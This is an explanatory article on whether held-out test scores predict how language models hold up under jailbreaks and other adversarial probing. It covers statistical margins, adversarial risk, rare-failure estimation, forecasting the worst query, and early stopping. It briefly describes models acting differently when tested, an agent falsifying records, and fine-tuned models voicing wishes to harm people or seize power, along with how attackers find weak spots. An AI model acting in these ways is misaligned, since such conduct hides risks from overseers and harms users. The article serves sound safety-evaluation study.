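# Does held-out validation predict AI safety behaviour under adversarial probing?

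## What does held-out validation measure, and what is adversarial probing?

Held-out validation is the usual way to estimate how a machine-learning model will perform on new cases. Developers set some examples aside, train the model on the rest, and score it on the ones they set aside. Adversarial probing is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a model behaves unsafely. People cite both as evidence that a model is safe, but they can give conflicting results for the same model. A chatbot that refuses 98% of the harmful requests in a held-out set may still comply with one of them after someone spends an afternoon rewording it.

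Whether the held-out score predicts the outcome of such a search depends first on what the score estimates, which can be stated fairly exactly.

### Training, validation and test sets

Suppose a developer wants a language model to refuse harmful requests. She shuffles several thousand such requests and divides them into three sets. She trains the model on the training set and uses the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose one. She sets aside the test set, here 1,000 requests, until the choice is final, then uses it to calculate the estimate she reports. The validation and test sets are both called held-out sets because the model isn't trained on them.

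Held-out examples help detect overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training examples very well by picking up details that hold only for them. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025), a university textbook, gives an extreme case. A program has to work out from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day, and it may use any rule. If it is given the answers for half of the students, it can reproduce them all and make no errors on its training set. It can only guess for the other half, so it errs on about a quarter of all students. The refusal model might overfit by refusing any request that shares a phrase with its training requests but complying when a training request is reworded, and the training score would not reveal this.

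Early stopping uses the validation set to limit overfitting. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. She then scores each one on the validation set and keeps the one with the best score instead of the last one. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, point out that saving the best checkpoint is common practice and amounts to early stopping, although in ordinary training the score tends to improve until the end, so the best checkpoint is often the last. The procedure can only select for behaviour that the validation set tests. If the set contains only plainly worded requests, the developer gets the checkpoint that best refuses those requests, and she has to test its behaviour under attack separately.

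### How far can the measured rate be from the true one?

The chosen model complies with 20 of the 1,000 test requests, a measured unsafe rate of 2%. The developer wants to know the true rate, which is the probability that the model complies with a new request. To estimate it from the measured rate, she has to assume that the test requests and later requests are independent draws from the same distribution. This means that any later request could just as well have appeared in the test set, and that drawing one request doesn't change the chance of drawing any other. She must also have finalized the model before looking at the test set.

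Under those assumptions Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|measured rate − true rate| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of test cases and δ is the risk she accepts of having drawn a misleading sample. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(40) is about 3.69. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.00184, and the square root of that is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. So she can be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than about 6.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many requests.

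Hoeffding's inequality is crude because it ignores the measured rate, and rates near zero vary less from sample to sample than rates near a half. An exact binomial calculation for 20 failures in 1,000 gives an interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful because it holds for any rate and extends easily to the case where the developer has picked the model by its score.

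That case matters for early stopping. The checkpoint with the best validation score won partly by merit and partly by luck, so its score tends to be too high. Seldin compares this with choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each, since with enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye. To account for luck, the developer can divide the risk δ equally among the 50 checkpoints, so that all 50 margins hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The term 2/δ then becomes 100/δ. If the validation set also has 1,000 requests, ln(2,000) is about 7.60 and the margin grows from 4.3 to about 6.2 points. The margin grows slowly with the number of checkpoints because that number appears inside a logarithm; with 5,000 checkpoints it would be 7.8 points. Alternatively, she can score the winner once on the test set, which the three-way split keeps untouched for this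 purpose, and the margin is again 4.3 points.

This calculation assumes that the 50 candidates would have been the same whatever the validation set contained. Saved checkpoints from one training run meet this condition, but it fails when a developer changes the training data in response to a disappointing score and then reuses the same held-out set. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the error for k models chosen independently of n test cases is on the order of √(log k / n), but a simple strategy that reacts to earlier scores can bias the estimate by as much as √(k/n). For 50 models and 1,000 cases, that is about 22 points, ignoring constants. The same paper cites replication studies in which popular benchmarks held up well after years of reuse, so the worst case is probably not typical. Still, according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a test set is no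 longer strictly a test set once its results have leaked to the modeller.

Real safety tests are often much smaller than 1,000 cases. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the common jailbreaking datasets typically hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that some published evaluations used as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. The paper also rechecks a claim that OpenAI's o1 model was better than earlier models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. On the two public datasets alone, of 313 and 250 prompts, the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been inconclusive at the usual 5% level, but larger internal datasets did support the claim.

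Test requests may not be independent, and this can go unnoticed. Beyer and colleagues describe two widely used prompt sets, AdvBench and XSTest, as highly repetitive in structure. In an extreme case, 1,000 test requests would be 100 requests in ten near-identical wordings each, and the model would treat all ten alike. The developer would report a sample size of 1,000, but the effective sample size would be 100 and the margin 13.6 points.

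### Three reasons why later results differ from the test

Suppose the developer reviews a large sample of real harmful requests some months after release and finds that the model complied with 9% of them, compared with 2% in the test.

Part of the gap may be sampling noise, the error that comes from testing on a finite random sample of cases. It can raise or lower the result, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds its likely size. With a margin of 4.3 points, noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 7 points.

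A distribution shift, a difference between the kind of cases tested and the kind met later, is more plausible. Many shifts happen for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, a service may open in another country and start receiving requests in Portuguese or at the end of long conversations, whereas the prompts in most safety datasets are short, single-turn and in English, as Beyer and colleagues note. Seldin gives the example of a language model that learned from *The Wall Street Journal* and is then used on Twitter. Because nobody picked the new cases for their effect on the model, the unsafe rate may rise a lot, barely move, or fall. The developer also has a straightforward remedy, which is to test a sample of the new cases and compute a new margin.

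In the remaining case, requests shift toward certain inputs because the model fails on them. People who want forbidden help try different wordings, keep the ones that work and pass them on, so the incoming requests cluster on the model's weak spots. A model with a low average failure rate can still have many weak spots. Seldin gives the example of spam filtering, where nobody can assume that new spam comes from the same distribution as the old, because the senders are trying to get past the filter. This kind of shift raises the unsafe rate. It also makes resampling less useful, because once the developer has fixed the weaknesses in her new sample, the attackers look for others.

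A larger test set reduces only the sampling noise. With a million test requests, the margin would fall to 0.14 points. The developer would then know almost exactly how often the model complies with requests like those in the test set, but she would learn nothing more about how it responds to the requests attackers later choose.

### The vocabulary of adversarial probing

The people who probe a model may be the developer's own staff, outside contractors, academics or real wrongdoers, and programs now do much of the searching. Some terms recur:

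- A jailbreak is an input that makes a model break the rules its developer set for it. Usually the attacker is the user.
- A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party plants in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. Here the user may be the victim.
- A fixed attack set is a list of adversarial inputs that somebody wrote before the tested model or defence and does not change in response to it.
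- An adaptive attacker is a person or program that changes its next attempt according to how the tested system responds or how its developers built it.
- An attack budget is the number of attempts, or the computing, money or expert time, that an attacker may spend.
- A judge is a model or classifier that decides whether an output counts as unsafe. Some evaluators have people do this job, or have people check the judge's decisions.

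A fixed attack set can also be used for held-out validation. If a developer trains on a randomly chosen half of a list of jailbreaks and tests on the other half, Hoeffding's inequality applies as before, and the score estimates performance on further jailbreaks of the same kind. An adaptive attacker's inputs, however, depend on the model under test, so they are not drawn from a distribution that existed beforehand. An evaluator can still sample harmful goals at random and measure how often a particular attacker achieves them, but the estimate applies only to that attacker with that budget.

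Attack success rate can mean either the share of attempts that produce unsafe output or the share of harmful goals for which at least one attempt does, and the two can differ by a large factor. Suppose a tester pursues 100 harmful goals with 50 attempts at each, and 60 of the 5,000 attempts succeed, spread over 40 goals. The success rate is 1.2% per attempt and 40% per goal. Beyer and colleagues make the related complaint that publications often fail to distinguish attacks given one try with a carefully prepared prompt from attacks repeated until something works. Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to mistake a safe output for an unsafe one.

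Budgets vary just as widely. One well-known automated attack needs 256,000 forward passes through a network for a single harmful request at its default settings, while another needs at most 60 responses from the tested model. Even the same attack on the same model can produce different success rates. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with small variations in prompt formatting, input filtering and numerical precision, and its success rate on the same 100 harmful requests ranged from 71% to 85%. The choice of requests cannot explain this spread, but randomness in the attack's search may explain some of it.

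There is also no agreed measure of how hard a model is to break. Worst-case robustness would mean that no input produces an undesired output. Beyer and colleagues observe that most research instead ranks models by how often existing attacks break them, or by how much effort those attacks take. A claim that a model is robust therefore usually means that it withstood the attacks someone tried.

### Probing for misuse and probing for misalignment

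Much of this vocabulary concerns misuse. In probing for misuse, the tester plays a user who seeks forbidden help, such as help with a fraud, and the model fails if it gives that help. In probing for misalignment, an evaluator looks for harmful conduct that nobody asked for. For example, the evaluator might give an AI agent some ordinary bookkeeping and check whether it falsifies an entry to meet a target.

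When testers probe for misuse, they imitate what real attackers will do after release, so the distribution shift to worry about is the one attackers choose. With misalignment, there is often nobody in deployment trying to cause the failure. Evaluators search for it because it may be rare and its triggers hard to guess, yet a widely used model may encounter those triggers by accident. An ordinary distribution shift could be enough to cause the failure. Misuse and misalignment can overlap, since a prompt injection can lead an agent to harm the user it works for. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which would make the evaluator's sample unrepresentative of its behaviour in deployment.

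The developer's 1,000 test requests all ask for something harmful, so they test only for misuse. Even a perfect refusal score would give no estimate of how often the model does harm when the request is innocent.

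## Why can a model pass a held-out test and still fail when someone searches for failures?

The developer's measured unsafe rate of 2% is an average over requests that nobody chose for their effect on the model. Someone who searches for failures looks for the inputs on which the model does worst. Machine-learning theory distinguishes these as average risk and adversarial risk, and average risk can be tiny even when adversarial risk is close to 100%.

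### Average risk and adversarial risk

Write f for the model, x for an input, and loss(f, x) for how badly the model does on that input. In a refusal test the loss is 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The average risk is

E[ loss(f, x) ]

where E stands for the average over inputs drawn from the test distribution. With a loss of 0 or 1 this is the true unsafe rate, which the developer can estimate to within Hoeffding's margin.

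Adversarial risk adds an attacker who may change each input before the model receives it:

E[ max over permitted changes a of loss(f, a(x)) ]

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) defines adversarial risk this way for changes added to a numerical input, such as small alterations to an image's pixels. For a chatbot, the permitted changes might be all rewordings that still ask for the same thing. If leaving the input unchanged is also permitted, adversarial risk is at least as high as average risk and can be far higher.

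Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word each harmful goal, all equally likely to appear in the test. One model complies with every wording of one goal in 1,000 and refuses everything else. Its average risk is 0.1%, and its adversarial risk is also 0.1%, because rewording never helps an attacker. A second model has one bad wording for each goal. Its average risk is also 0.1%, but an attacker who finds the bad wording succeeds every time, so its adversarial risk is 100%. A test that draws goals and wordings at random gives both models the same expected score.

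If each goal has K equally likely wordings, the adversarial risk is at most K times the average risk. A paragraph of English can be reworded in so many ways that this limit is far above 100% and therefore useless to the developer.

A useful limit needs a further assumption about the model. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) proves such a limit under a weak Lipschitz condition, which roughly means that a small change to the input can change the loss only slightly. Language models probably don't meet this condition when users reword their requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model paraphrase 309 harmful queries 25 times each, without trying to get past any safeguards. For one query about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in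 8 million tries, but 28% of the time for the worst of the 25 paraphrases. The first figure is too small for them to have confirmed by plain sampling, but they did check that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produce harmful answers after fewer tries.

*Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* also observes that adversarial risk equals ordinary average risk over the distribution of inputs after the attacker has changed them. Since that distribution depends on the model, a sample from it can go out of date when the developer retrains the model. If she trains the second model above to refuse all its bad wordings, and the training happens to create a new bad wording for each goal, the retrained model will have no failures on her old list, but its adversarial risk will still be 100%.

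Evaluators can't check every permitted change to a piece of text, so the worst result they find can only understate the adversarial risk.

### What a clean test leaves open

A random test leaves some uncertainty about the true failure rate, and even an unskilled attacker can benefit from it. Suppose the developer retrains her model and tests it on 1,000 fresh requests, and this time it refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^1,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives p of about 0.3%, so she can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. Dividing three by the number of cases, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three, gives about the same limit.

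The true rate may of course be much lower, or zero. But suppose it is 0.3%, and an attacker sends requests drawn like those in the test. The chance of at least one failure in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

which is about 26% for 100 attempts and 95% for 1,000. A rate that the developer can't rule out with 1,000 clean results is one that a patient attacker can exploit with about 1,000 tries.

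Most common test sets are large enough to detect a failure rate of 1% but too small to reliably detect a rate of 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT 73.1% of the time, and all 520 prompts in AdvBench 59.4% of the time. To bring the chance of a false clean result below 5%, an evaluator needs more than 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight suites the paper reviews has 2,100. For a true rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have that many.

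Heavy use exposes rare failures just as repeated attempts by one person do. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a service that receives a million such requests a day would give 3,000 unsafe answers a day on average, even if nobody were searching for failures.

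The formula for k attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true when an attacker repeats one request. If the model fails 0.3% of the time on every request, repeating any of them 1,000 times will very probably work. If it always fails on three requests in 1,000 and never on the others, repeating a request doesn't help. Most models fall between these two cases. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming, the success rate for a single prompt approaches 100% exponentially fast as attempts accumulate, but the average over many prompts approaches it much more slowly because the hardest prompts take many more attempts.

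Angell and colleagues measured the effect of asking a model the same question repeatedly. They gave five open models the 313 StrongREJECT queries, without any jailbreak. For each query, they took the single answer a model gives when it always picks its most likely next word, then drew 10,000 random answers. The share of queries with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. The Llama and Qwen models scored the same on a single answer but were 10 percentage points apart after repetition.

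These figures probably include some false alarms. An automated judge scored the answers, and if it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of queries that got 10,000 safe answers would still have at least one marked harmful. The difference between models is harder to explain by false alarms, unless the judge makes more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.

An evaluator can sometimes estimate the success rate over many attempts without making them all. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each query's success rate as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It fits the curve to a small number of attempts per query, then estimates the success rate for a larger number. This extends the average-risk approach to a persistent attacker, as long as the attacker keeps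 drawing attempts in the same way.

### What feedback adds to a search

If a model accepts only 10,000 different inputs and 10 of them lead to unsafe output, its average risk is 0.1%. But a real attacker can learn from each attempt.

The developer tests 500 different inputs chosen at random. Each unsafe input has a 95% chance of being outside her sample, so the chance that she misses all ten is about 0.95^10, or 60%. She would have to test about 2,600 inputs, more than a quarter of the total, for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

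An attacker who samples blindly does no better. With one input in 1,000 unsafe, he needs about 1,000 tries on average.

With ideal feedback, the attacker can split the remaining candidates in half and learn from the model's response which half contains an unsafe input. The first response narrows 10,000 candidates to 5,000, the second to 2,500, and after at most 14 responses he has found an unsafe input. The model still has the same ten unsafe inputs and the same average risk as before.

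No real model gives feedback this good. If a model gave the same refusal to every input that didn't cause a failure, an attacker would learn only that each input didn't work, and would be back to blind sampling. Real attackers are usually between these two extremes. They may notice that one wording got a partial answer and another a refusal, or, if they have the model's weights, calculate which changes to the input make a forbidden answer more likely. How quickly they find a failure depends on how much these signals reveal, which a held-out score doesn't measure.

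In the opposite case, failures are common enough to estimate but nearly impossible to find on purpose. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that returns the SHA-256 hash of its input, a random-looking code. The probability of a given code is easy to calculate, but finding an input that produces it is computationally infeasible. If a model's failures were scattered like this, a low average risk would be a good guide to the risk from attackers. Angell and colleagues' paraphrases suggest that failures are often easier to find, since 25 ordinary rewordings were sometimes enough.

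### Models with equal scores can behave differently

A developer usually chooses a model by its held-out score, but many quite different models may share the best score. She might train two models that each refuse 98% of the harmful requests in her test set. One has learned to recognize harmful purposes, and the other has learned a list of words that tend to appear in harmful requests. As long as the test requests contain those words, she can't tell the models apart by their scores, but an attacker who avoids the words soon could.

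D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, varying only the random choices made in fine-tuning. They then stress-tested all the copies on images that were pixelated, blurred or otherwise altered, and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

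| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies performed almost identically on the held-out images, but the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images. Among copies of the same model, the held-out score also gave little indication of which would do well on the altered images, as the correlations were weak and all their 95% confidence intervals included zero.

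When D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of the same model with different random seeds, the copies failed to different degrees. The training data had left the relevant behaviour open, and it depended on the seed. Failures like this are usually explained by training data that taught the model something false about the world. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. That can't fully explain the failures in their experiments, because every copy would then have failed in the same way.

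They found similar effects in medical models. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set, and a statistical check suggested that the smaller number of new images did not explain the difference. The evidence was weaker for a skin-condition classifier. Only one skin type showed variation that chance did not easily explain, and they call that analysis exploratory.

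Held-out accuracy may still predict which of two models is more robust when their scores differ by 10 points, but not when they differ by 0.1. The correlations within each group were bound to be weak because the copies' held-out scores hardly differed, and those small differences looked like sampling noise. Between the two groups, BiT beat ResNet-50 on the held-out images and on every stress test in the table. D'Amour and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger models with more data improved on both kinds of test together.

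The stress tests were also fixed sets of images rather than attacks. But if copies of a model already differ on a fixed set of blurry photographs, there is little reason to expect them to be equally hard to attack. So if a model passes a stress test and the developer later retrains it with a new seed, an unchanged held-out score doesn't show that the new version would pass the same test.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

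Average risk limits the risk under attack if no input is more than C times as likely to come from attackers as from the test distribution. The unsafe rate on the attackers' inputs is then at most C times the average risk. In the example with 10,000 inputs, an attacker who always sends the same unsafe input makes it 10,000 times as likely as before, so C is 10,000. With an average risk of 0.1%, the limit is 1,000%, which is useless. But for a model with many more possible inputs and an average risk of one in 10 billion, the same C would give a limit of one in a million.

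An extremely low average risk would offer some protection if anyone could measure it, but random testing can't. Wu and Hilton point out that when a failure is much rarer than one in n, a test of n inputs will almost always find none, so it can't distinguish a true rate of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. They compared two other ways to estimate the rate.

The first is importance sampling. The evaluator draws inputs from a distribution that makes failures more common and corrects for this by weighting each result by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's original probability and q(x) its new one. Suppose she has reason to believe all ten unsafe inputs in the earlier example are among a certain 100. She samples only from those 100 and finds that 10% are unsafe. Each of the 100 was 100 times less likely under the original distribution, so she divides by 100 and gets 0.1%, the correct average risk. This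 takes a few dozen tests instead of several thousand.

The second approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability of a failure even if no one has found one. The evaluator records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model would fail.

Wu and Hilton tested both methods on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. As a stand-in for a failure, they used the model producing a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to learn the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Both methods beat random sampling, and importance sampling was the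 more accurate of the two.

Importance sampling still depends on a search. If the search never reaches a failure, the estimate is zero, the same as for a safe model. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that this often happens for the rarest outputs. The leading form of activation extrapolation avoids the zeros but tends to overestimate. They propose a third method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million event can be six successive one-in-ten events. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, this method did better than the older extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the extrapolation method could do better because it errs on the high side,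 so someone auditing for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

Both studies concern single tokens and artificial inputs whose probabilities the evaluator knows exactly. Angell and colleagues bring importance sampling closer to realistic safety testing by applying it to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They alter the model's internal activations so that it complies more often, sample answers from this unsafe version, and reweight them to match the original model's probabilities. With 500 samples they could estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model would need. The method requires access to the model's weights and estimates the risk for one query at a time, so it doesn't measure the risk from queries the developer hasn't seen.

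### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make probably the best case that a small test can predict rare failures on a much larger scale. A model may refuse two queries when a tester tries each once, even though one would succeed once in 1,000 tries and the other once in a billion. They call a query's chance of success its elicitation probability. Measuring it over many queries gives an evaluator a curve to extrapolate, even if she hasn't seen a single failure.

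The procedure, which they call the Gumbel-tail method after a distribution used in the statistics of extremes, has five steps:

1. Draw m test queries and measure the elicitation probability p of each, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the small probabilities. A higher score means a more dangerous query.
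3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of test queries that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the top query and 10/m for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points. Extreme-value theory implies that the far tail is close to a straight line on this scale for a wide class of distributions.
5. To forecast the worst of n future queries, set S = 1/n, read the score off the line, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

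Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest elicitation probability is 10^-3 and the tenth-highest is 10^-4, with the other eight on a straight line between them on the ψ scale. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, as queries become ten times rarer. If the line continues, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the worst query's exponent by 0.75 again. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore have an exponent of 2.25, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7. The forecast is therefore that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one that elicits the behaviour about 2% of the time, although no query in the test did so more than 0.1% of the time.

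Jones and colleagues also use the same line to forecast how many queries will exceed a chosen danger level, and the chance that at least one of n queries, each tried once, will produce the behaviour.

The forecasts were checked on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 model-written queries on each. Each forecast used a test of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The Gumbel-tail method came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Its average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 log scale), but most of the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Larger tests made the forecasts more accurate. In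 forecasts of how many queries would exceed a danger level, the Gumbel-tail method's average error was a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was off by a factor of 2,000 or more.

Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts for the worst query had an average absolute error of 0.17 in probability, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether some query would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast misaligned choices, such as a preference for gaining power, under 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job. The average absolute error for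 the worst prompt was 0.05, but the test used multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does when it is free to act.

Angell and colleagues made a related forecast with their own estimates. They pooled the 7,725 paraphrases from their rewording experiment, put a random 30% in a test set, and used those to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. The predictions were close. But each query had 25 paraphrases split at random, so nearly every query in the larger set had several near-copies in the test set, and the result shows little about queries on new subjects. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model, instead of changing the estimator, to try to make the model's tail risk easier to forecast.

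All these forecasts assume that test queries and later queries are independent draws from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and call their simulated adversaries non-adaptive, because the 100,000 queries on each topic came from one set of instructions and none depended on the model's earlier replies. An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption by taking the best of the first 100 queries, trying variations on it, keeping the best of those and repeating. The later queries then come from a distribution that the test never sampled. The line fitted to the ten highest scores describes how fast the worst case grows when someone draws more queries at random, not when someone keeps improving the best query so far. In Angell and colleagues' xenophobia example, 25 rewordings of one query raised the estimated probability of harm about two-million-fold, and an adaptive attacker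 would go on to vary the best of those 25.

Forecasting is still useful alongside a search because, as Jones and colleagues point out, an optimizer may find a failure so rare that no user would ever encounter it, or miss a common one by searching the wrong kind of input. They suggest updating the forecast after release, using the queries the model receives. That would help with attackers who change their methods gradually, but a forecast fitted to past queries can't account for a newly invented method.

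## Does early stopping protect safety behaviour against attack?

In early stopping, developers use a held-out score to choose which checkpoint to keep as well as to evaluate it. This should select a checkpoint that resists attack well if the score improves whenever resistance does. Otherwise, it may keep a checkpoint that is easy to attack and discard a more resistant one. Experiments have found both outcomes, first in image classifiers and more recently in language models.

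### Image classifiers trained on attacked images

Rice and colleagues studied adversarial training, in which a program attacks each training image by changing its pixels slightly, within a fixed limit, to raise the classifier's error. The classifier then learns to label the changed image correctly, which amounts to minimizing adversarial risk on the training set. The classifier's robust error is the share of attacked images it mislabels.

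The last checkpoint is often the best in ordinary training, but Rice and colleagues found that during adversarial training, robust error on the test set fell for a while and then rose, even as robust error on the training set kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one large network's robust test error fell to 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. On the much larger ImageNet, further training of a published robust model raised its robust test error from 62.7% to 85.5%.

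Validation on unattacked images would not have revealed the problem on CIFAR-10. The same network's error on unattacked test images was 13.9% at its most robust checkpoint and 13.4% at the end of training. A developer using that error to choose between them would have kept the final version, which was 8 points worse under attack.

Rice and colleagues instead held out 1,000 images, attacked them, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error. With a smaller network, that checkpoint had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint chosen using the test set itself.

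The choice added only 0.2 points to the error, even though a sample of 1,000 has a margin of about 3 points at an error rate near 47%. The margin matters less here because the choice depends on differences between checkpoints, and an unusually hard sample of images raises the error of all of them. The validation and test images also came from the same dataset and were subjected to the same attack. That attack adapts to each checkpoint but follows a fixed procedure, so the validation score is a fair estimate for that procedure, though not for a different attack.

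The choice of checkpoint can matter as much as the training method. Researchers had regarded TRADES, a method with a reported robust error of 43.4%, as a substantial advance on standard adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on an early checkpoint chosen by its test performance. When they chose a checkpoint for standard adversarial training the same way, with the same kind of network and the same attack, its robust error was 42.3%.

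Later work traced much of the robust overfitting to a shortage of data. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the classifier memorizes labels that are too confident. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, so their attacked versions shouldn't be labelled with 100% certainty. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10, and robust overfitting disappeared.

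Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, found the same effect with images from a generative model. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong standard suite of attacks. Without generated images, the checkpoint chosen by validation came from epoch 86 of 400 and had 54.57% accuracy, while the last one had 44.89%. With 20 million generated images, the chosen checkpoint came from epoch 370 and had 63.69%, while the last one had 63.84%. In another series of runs, training to the end lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with no generated images, 5.4 with 100,000, 0.8 with 200,000 and none with 500,000. Wang and colleagues still stop early by default, but it makes almost no difference with that many generated images.

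### When the validation attack is too weak

The attack used for validation can sometimes be weaker than the one used for final scoring. Rebuffi and colleagues chose checkpoints with one attack on 1,024 held-out images, then scored them under a stronger mixture of attacks. Wang and colleagues also chose checkpoints with a weaker attack. When they trained without generated images, the chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 9.0 points under that attack and by 9.7 under AutoAttack. Both attacks have the same limit on pixel changes, which probably helps the ranking of checkpoints carry over.

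The method can fail when validation uses a much weaker attack. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter studied adversarial training with an attack that takes one step instead of many, which makes training much faster. They found that this training can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the classifier learns to withstand the single-step attack but remains vulnerable to a stronger one. A developer who also validated with the single-step attack could measure a low robust error for a classifier with almost no robustness.

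Rice and colleagues distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting by where each can be detected. Robust overfitting appears under the attack used in training, but only on new images. Catastrophic overfitting appears even on the training images, but only under a stronger attack, so developers can detect it by periodically running a stronger attack on a small batch of those images. Avoiding one doesn't rule out the other. Rice and colleagues prevented catastrophic overfitting in a long single-step run by making the step smaller, but robust error on the test set still rose from 53.7% to 59.8% late in training.

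### Emergent misalignment in language models

Attacks on image models are easy to define mathematically, and a developer can run the same attack at every checkpoint. With a language model, she also has to decide which kinds of misbehaviour to test for, and fine-tuning can produce kinds she didn't expect.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and the model then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

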